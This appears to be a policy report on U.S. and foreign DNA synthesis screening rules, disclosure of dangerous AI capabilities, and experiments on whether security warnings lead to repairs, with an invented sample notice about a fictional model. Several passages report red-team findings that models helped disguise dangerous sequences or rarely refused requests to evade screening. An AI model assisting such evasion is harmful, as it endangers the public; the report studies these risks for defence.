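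The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the policy's requirements. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years, and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that NIST has verified. The software's operators must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years.

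NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening software by trying to evade it. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes the programme it already had on the subject. CAISI is part of NIST, so if it found that a new model helped people get dangerous orders past suppliers, it could tell the colleagues at NIST responsible for fixing the problem. No other biological response has such a short route from testing a model to acting on the result. UK AISI likewise belongs to the department that wrote Britain's screening guidance.

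But the American policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories or individuals. Suppliers that serve only those customers don't have to screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other weaknesses that experts described to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought some of its key wording was vague enough for a determined buyer to exploit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he worried that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding.

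Congress could close the biggest gap by requiring every supplier to screen orders. Bills in both chambers, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, have bipartisan support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter supporting legislation, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA companies. Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to want a law, since they compete with firms that save money by not screening. Neither bill has become law, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

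Britain's October 2024 guidance asks suppliers to screen orders and customers but has no penalties, and the government doesn't appear to have made it binding. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding rules, which still need approval. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may spread anyway, because foreign suppliers that want American customers will have to meet them.

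### The scenario of the improved design tool

The 2024 proposal for Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities included a biological scenario as well as the cyber one. In it, researchers testing an improved version of a developer's AI biological design tool before release discover that it can help design dangerous pathogens, and that suppliers' screening software might not recognise the designs. They expect many more people to be able to build a similar tool within six to 12 months, and some of those people might publish theirs.

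| Step in the scenario | Who would do it in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside researchers test the tool before release | Nobody has to, though some developers arrange it |
| The developer or researchers report the finding to a national coordinator | No owner, because there is no coordinator |
| The coordinator alerts a lead agency for AI and biology | No owner |
| The lead agency checks the finding in a secure laboratory | No owner, though Defense and Energy laboratories could do it |
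| Agencies keep track of this tool and similar ones | Partly UK AISI, through its research |
| Agencies ask the developer to restrict access | No owner, and of little use once the weights are public |
| Government and suppliers develop screening that doesn't rely only on similarity to known sequences | NIST, if it gets the money |
| The tool attaches a signed certificate to each design, so suppliers can check its purpose | No owner |
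| BARDA uses the tool to develop vaccines and antibodies | BARDA could, but has no published duty to |

The first steps are the weakest. Since no federal law requires the developer to report, the testers might have to contact CAISI or someone they know at a health agency. The proposal suggested that the Defense Department or the health department lead a working group on AI and biology, with help from OSTP, Homeland Security, the CDC, NIH and the State Department. All of these agencies still exist, but nobody seems to have put one of them in charge. The TRAINS Taskforce brings several of them together for testing, and it could probably arrange the laboratory check if asked.

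Screening has improved the most since 2024. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four programs that their makers had updated to recognise sequences altered by AI. Two worked well, even on short pieces, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. Horvitz still calls for new methods, because better design tools may eventually produce sequences that no longer resemble any sequence on a screening list.

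If the developer had already published the weights, restricting access would be useless, and a user could remove the code that adds certificates. Suppliers could still refuse orders without a certificate, but that would also block researchers who design DNA by other means. Better screening and new countermeasures would help, but the government would have less time for both because it couldn't count on the six to 12 months before others had the tool. The November policy alone needs 340 days to take full effect.

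### Whether a warning would help defenders or attackers

A public warning about a released model shows people with bad intentions which model to download. In biology, they may gain more from it than defenders do, because a hospital can't do much within a week of learning that a model is good at virology. Officials may also hesitate to spend billions on a threat that nobody has carried out, particularly when the best laboratory trial found no significant uplift. If they don't act, the warning will mainly have helped people who want to misuse the model find it.

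However, attackers can learn a lot without a government's help. Developers publish their models' science scores, and anyone with the weights can ask the model questions. Withholding a warning also leaves suppliers and health agencies unprepared. UK AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of an ability and when attackers can use it in practice. Defenders can use that time only if someone tells them about the ability. The argument for warning is stronger when the recipient can act soon, as a DNA supplier can, than when the only possible response is a vaccine programme that would take years.

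A warning can help attackers as well as defenders, depending on what it contains. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want policies and disclosures to keep enough "strategic ambiguity" that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Their organization, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, also wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030. These aims conflict to some extent, because publishing the names of suppliers that don't screen would put pressure on them but also tell attackers where to order. UK AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tests secret, and its trends report doesn't compare individual models. Attackers learn very little from the report, but defenders can't tell from it which models are the problem. CAISI took a greater risk when it reported that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology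 questions more readily than American models. The risk was probably still small, because CAISI published no dangerous answers and didn't say whether the model's answers were correct.

Private warnings have worked when somebody could fix the problem. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft found that AI could disguise dangerous sequences from screening software. They told suppliers and government officials, helped to develop a fix, and did not publish until October 2025, when they restricted the most sensitive material to approved researchers who asked for it. This autumn SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help evading screening if OpenAI's external filters were off. Before releasing the model on 17 November, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of these requests. If the model had been open-weight, SecureBio could still have warned the suppliers.

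A government could write different versions of a biological warning for different audiences, much as a CERT could with a cyber warning. Screening companies would get the sequences or methods that their software misses, and health agencies would learn roughly what kind of threat to expect and how soon. The public notice might say only that every supplier should update its software. In the United States, no published rule specifies who would decide what each version contains.

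## Whether defenders act on the warnings they receive

Security warnings get some people to repair their systems, but in several large experiments most recipients did nothing. The most effective warnings identified a problem in a particular machine or website and explained how to fix it, which a warning about an AI model usually can't do. No published experiment seems to have tested warnings about AI models' cyber or biological capabilities, so the best available evidence comes from warnings about software flaws and badly configured systems.

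### Experiments with a control group

Heartbleed was a flaw in widely used encryption software that let strangers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. About three weeks after it became public in April 2014, researchers scanned the internet and found 588,686 machines that still had it. They excluded devices that the owners probably couldn't patch and collected about 4,600 contact addresses for the operators of the rest. They emailed a random half of these contacts on 28 April and used the other half as a control group until emailing them on 7 May.

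Within a day, 20.6 percent of the operators who were emailed had started repairs, compared with 10.8 percent of those who had not been emailed. After eight days the figures were 39.5 and 26.8 percent. The email got about 13 more operators in every hundred to act, although an operator counted as soon as one of its machines was fixed. All 17 operators who answered a survey already knew about Heartbleed, but most had missed the machines listed in the email or didn't control them directly. The sample is tiny, but the answers suggest that the list of machines was the useful part of the email.

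*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested whom to warn about security problems and how. The researchers sent warnings about industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet, misconfigured firewalls, and servers that attackers were using to flood other networks with traffic. Some network operators got a short email, some a short email with a link, and others a detailed email. For other machines, the researchers instead told the country's national CERT or asked US-CERT, now part of CISA, to pass the information on.

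Detailed emails sent directly to operators worked best. After two weeks, operators who received them were three times as likely as the control group to have fixed a control system, and 2.4 times as likely to have fixed a firewall. But at most 18 percent had fixed anything, about 11 percentage points more than without a warning. Going through CERTs was slower and less effective. Two days after the firewall warnings, 9.8 percent of the operators who got a detailed email had acted, compared with 3.1 percent when the researchers told the national CERT and 1.4 percent when they told US-CERT. The researchers suspected that US-CERT hadn't passed the warnings on.

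The warnings had nearly all of their effect in the first few days, and a second email a month later made no difference. Detailed messages did better than short ones, but chance could explain the gap. German and Dutch operators responded less to messages in their own languages than to English ones, perhaps because a translated email from an American university looked like a scam.

National CERTs did much better in *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024), which describes three rounds of warnings about a mistake that let outsiders change Domain Name System (DNS) records. In the second round, in 2018, the researchers contacted 168 national teams and linked to a website where each could compare its country's progress with the others'. By the end, owners had fixed 98 percent of the vulnerable domains and 54 percent of the vulnerable servers. But the rounds were months apart, so some of the repairs would have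 happened anyway, and the researchers had no unwarned countries for comparison because they told every national team with affected systems.

Many warnings never reach anyone. In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), researchers with a list of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites sent 35,832 reports, and only 2,064 (5.8 percent) got through. When an owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40 percent, which works out to roughly two repairs per hundred reports sent. After a month, about three-quarters of the sites were still vulnerable, barely fewer than without the campaign.

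In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues followed up with more than 24,000 domains and found that spam filters and distrust were part of the problem. Some owners understood the warning but still hesitated to make repairs. Phone calls and social media didn't look clearly better than email, but *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) points out that this part of the study spread 364 messages over ten groups, too few for a general conclusion.

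Paper letters seem to help. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) compared letters and emails to website operators, with and without a description of a possible attack, against a control group. Letters raised the repair rate by up to 25 percentage points. Describing the attack sometimes lowered the rate, which is a bad sign for capability warnings because they consist largely of such descriptions.

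*Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) reports that who sent a warning made a considerable difference in one study and little in others. The sender may matter more when their identity gives the recipient a reason to act. In *Effective Notification Campaigns*, researchers wrote to the owners of websites with a privacy mistake that could get them into legal trouble. After receiving a letter stressing the law from a legal research group, 76.3 percent of owners fixed the mistake, compared with 33.9 percent after an email stressing privacy from computer scientists.

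A stronger measure is to restrict the vulnerable system until somebody fixes it. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied an internet provider that did this to some customers' connections, although the customers could lift the restriction themselves. Of these customers, 87 percent fixed the problem, compared with 76 percent of those who got only an email. More than half of the customers who got no warning also stopped showing the problem, often because the vulnerable device was online only some of the time.

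| Experiment | Recipients | Repaired after a warning | Repaired without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | Network operators | 39.5% in eight days | 26.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Network operators | At most 18% in two weeks | About 7% |
| *Hey, You Have a Problem* | Website owners | About 25% in a month | Slightly less |
| *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* | Website owners | 56.6% | 9.2% |
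| Çetin and colleagues | Home internet customers | 76% by email, 87% with restrictions | More than half |

The repair rates aren't directly comparable, because some problems are much easier to fix than others. The last column matters most for judging official programmes, which rarely have a control group.

### What the agencies' own figures show

In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 warnings to organisations with an exposed device of a kind that ransomware gangs attack. After 852 of the warnings (49 percent), the organisation patched the device, protected it in another way or took it offline, according to *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities* (Radesky, Kennelley and Marquardt). CISA checked this by scanning again. It doesn't seem to have published such a rate for any later year.

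That is a good result compared with most of the experiments, and CISA's regional staff also follow up with recipients. But nobody knows how many of the 852 would have acted without a warning. CISA could find out by contacting organisations in random order and comparing those already warned with those still waiting. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) defends a similar delay because the risk is small and temporary and the results will protect many more people later. That argument is weaker when a gang may attack tomorrow. Still, if CISA can't contact everyone on the same day, some organisations have to wait anyway, and a random order would be at least as fair as most others.

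Cybersecurity Dive reports that infrastructure operators using CISA's free scanning also cut their average repair time from 60 to 30 days over the two years to August 2024. These operators chose to sign up, so they may care more about security than those that didn't.

Organisations repair the software flaws listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities faster than other flaws. In 2024 the security company Bitsight found a median repair time of 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for the rest, according to The Record. Federal agencies, which are bound by CISA's deadlines, were 63 percent more likely than other organisations to meet them. SC Media reports that organisations outside CISA's authority met the deadlines 40 percent of the time, and that local governments and schools were among the slowest.

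CISA's own count for 2023 is consistent with this. The number of catalogue flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72 percent in federal agencies and by 31 percent in local governments and critical infrastructure, according to SecurityWeek. Orders and deadlines probably explain part of the difference, but federal agencies also tend to have more security staff than local governments.

A deadline doesn't guarantee speed, either. Tenable found that government organisations took an average of 116 days to fix a Cisco flaw that spies were exploiting, although federal agencies had been given seven. The average may include state and local bodies, which had no deadline, and government was still among the three fastest sectors. Under the directive in force at the time, CISA set deadlines but didn't penalise agencies that missed them. The directive's replacement is too new to have produced results.

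Verizon's annual report on data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 they fully repaired 26 percent of the catalogue flaws on their systems, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median repair time rose from 32 to 43 days, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11. As a rough calculation, 38 percent of 11 and 26 percent of 16 both come to about four, so defenders may be fixing as many flaws as before while the number they need to fix grows. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, similarly describes them as "running harder than ever, and still falling behind". Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predates the rapid growth in AI-assisted flaw finding, so repair rates may have fallen further since.

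According to HSToday, the NCSC's 2025 review counted 13,178 organisations enrolled in its Early Warning service and 316,343 alerts sent, an average of 24 per organisation. The NCSC doesn't appear to have published how many recipients fixed the problems they were alerted to.

### Applying this to a capability warning

The best-supported way to get defenders to act on a warning is to name the affected system. A report that a model can break into company networks leaves readers to work out which of their own machines are at risk. The Heartbleed survey suggests that even competent operators miss some of these machines.

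Naming a clear action also helps, though the experiments rarely test this separately from the rest of a detailed message. Most capability warnings give sensible advice, such as to patch faster, but readers can't tell when they have finished. Testers can sometimes recommend a more definite step, such as disconnecting remote-access equipment if they find that a model is especially good at attacking it.

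It's uncertain how much more likely defenders are to act on a warning from a trusted sender. The Five Eyes statement in June came from some of the world's best-known security agencies but named no system to fix. Managers of small utilities may never have heard of CAISI and could reasonably mistake its emails for scams. They are more likely to open a letter from their state regulator or a message from a CISA adviser they have met.

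Deadlines should be easier to provide. If a developer says it will publish a model's weights in 11 days, that date is a natural deadline for disconnecting exposed equipment. But the evidence that deadlines work comes mostly from comparing federal agencies with everyone else, so a deadline that nobody enforces may have much less effect.

Here are two versions of a warning about an invented open-weight model, Marlin-4. The first only describes what the model can do:

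> **Notice: Marlin-4**
>
> We have tested Marlin-4, a new open-weight model. It can find and exploit weaknesses in remote-access products with little human help, and it is much better at this than earlier open-weight models. We expect attacks on critical infrastructure to become easier. Organisations should review their security controls and stay alert.

The second goes to one water utility. The company, product and address are also invented:

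> **Mill Road pumping station: please disconnect your remote-access gateway today.** On Monday, our scan found your Halden RG-20 gateway at internet address 203.0.113.24. It runs version 4.1, which has a flaw that lets strangers log in. Marlin-4, an AI model that anyone can download, broke into this version in eight of our ten tests. We don't know of any real attacks yet. **Today**, make sure your staff can run the pumps by hand, then disconnect the gateway from the internet. **By Wednesday**, ask your IT contractor to install version 4.3 and change every password on the gateway. You may forward this notice to them. **By Friday**, ask them to check the login records for anyone you don't recognise. If they find someone, call us before you reconnect anything. If nobody can install the update this week, leave the gateway disconnected. Our regional adviser will phone you tomorrow and can help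 for free. To check that this notice is genuine, call the number on our website.

The second version follows CISA's practice fairly closely. According to Campus Technology's *CISA's New Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot Helping Organizations Avoid Incidents* (2023), CISA's ransomware warnings give the device's manufacturer and model, its internet address, how CISA found the vulnerability and how to fix it, and recipients can check who sent them. The fallback for people who can't update also has a precedent in an October 2025 CISA alert about a flaw in a Windows update service, included in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*. The alert gave a command to check whether a server was at risk, the update to install, and two ways to block attacks in the meantime.

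Writing the second version takes much more work. Somebody has to run the model against the actual product, which CAISI could do, and find the exposed gateways and their owners, which CISA could do. The result is a vulnerability report that the model makes more urgent. If the testers know only that Marlin-4 is good at attacking networks in general, the best they can do is probably to tell all utilities to disconnect unneeded remote access by Friday. This instruction is less precise, but a manager can still carry it out and know when it is done.

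### What stops a warning on the way

Secrecy rules can stop a warning before it leaves the government. A utility manager can read a classified report only with a security clearance, which often takes months to get, and usually only in an approved room. The manager then can't describe it to the contractor who maintains the utility's equipment. Officials can write an unclassified version that leaves out secret sources and methods. This should be possible for most cyber warnings, because the utility only needs to know which product is affected and what to do about it, not how the testers got their result. But someone with the authority has to approve that version in time, which is difficult if attackers can download the model within days.

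Many warnings travel through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which send members the warnings relevant to their industry or group. ISACs may be good at this because their staff know the equipment that members use. But organisations that don't belong may miss the warnings, and membership often costs money. When federal support for the ISAC that serves state and local governments ended in 2025, the non-profit that runs it, the Center for Internet Security, covered more than $1 million a month in costs for over 19,000 organisations until members could take over, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. That is around $50 a month per organisation. Nearly all towns could afford that, but a town with no security staff may have nobody who sees the need and asks for the money.

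Small operators may also be unable to act on a warning they receive. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. Only ten of CISA's 1,754 ransomware warnings in 2023 went to the water sector. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that Congress fund help for local utilities and small businesses, and that technology companies contribute tools and expertise.

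Google's experience with hijacked websites suggests that contacting victims directly helps. More than 75 percent of site owners cleaned up their sites when Google could contact them directly, compared with 43 percent when it only put a warning in its search results, though the owners it could reach were probably more attentive to begin with. A fifth of owners made mistakes in the clean-up, and attackers hijacked more than 12 percent of the sites again within 30 days. A phone call from a CISA regional adviser could prevent some of these mistakes, but the agency now has fewer people to make the calls.

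Repeated warnings are another problem. Between 24 October and 19 November 2025, NASCUS, an association of credit union regulators, relayed at least seven CISA notices, on subjects ranging from a flaw in Samsung phones to securing Microsoft email servers.

 

Warnings will probably become more frequent as AI finds more flaws. *Make notifications great again* notes that the usual failures, such as wrong addresses and distrustful recipients, increase as senders issue more warnings.

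Nobody seems to have measured how much fatigue from repeated warnings reduces repairs. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, warnings about servers that attackers were using to flood other networks had no significant effect. The owners of such servers had already received several rounds of warnings and may have grown tired of them. Another possible explanation is that the attentive owners had already fixed their servers, leaving only people who ignore every warning.

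Capability warnings could easily make fatigue worse. CAISI and UK AISI published assessments of four new open-weight models between July and December 2026. If each had led to an urgent notice with the same advice, a utility would have received one every month or two. Agencies should probably save urgent notices for models that change which systems people need to fix, or how soon.

### Secrecy and publication

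The argument for secrecy is that defenders need a head start, like the one some organisations got from early access to Mythos. Once a model's weights are public, attackers have the model too, but they may not know what it does best. Attackers who read a notice that Marlin-4 can break into the Halden RG-20 would not have to discover this themselves.

The argument for publication is that governments can't privately reach everyone who needs to know. Contact lists are incomplete, emails get lost, and thousands of small utilities belong to no information-sharing group. Publication also lets outside experts check the finding. CSIS wants government reviews of models to be as transparent as possible, partly to build trust. A private warning reaches only the people officials choose to tell, and their superiors may not let them send it, as the White House's pause on CAISI's reports in June showed.

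Heartbleed provides some evidence for both sides. Researchers found no sign of large-scale attacks before the flaw became public, but scans by possible attackers began within 22 hours of its disclosure. Nearly all of the most prominent websites patched within a day. Several operating system makers had received no advance notice, which delayed repairs for their users.

For an open-weight model, a short delay before publishing a warning seems better than publishing it immediately. Officials could first tell the affected product's maker and any owners they can identify, then publish the general finding and the advice on a fixed date, if possible before the weights are released. They could withhold the attack method for longer. Keeping the whole warning secret for months makes much less sense, because once the weights are out, anyone can download the model and run the same tests.
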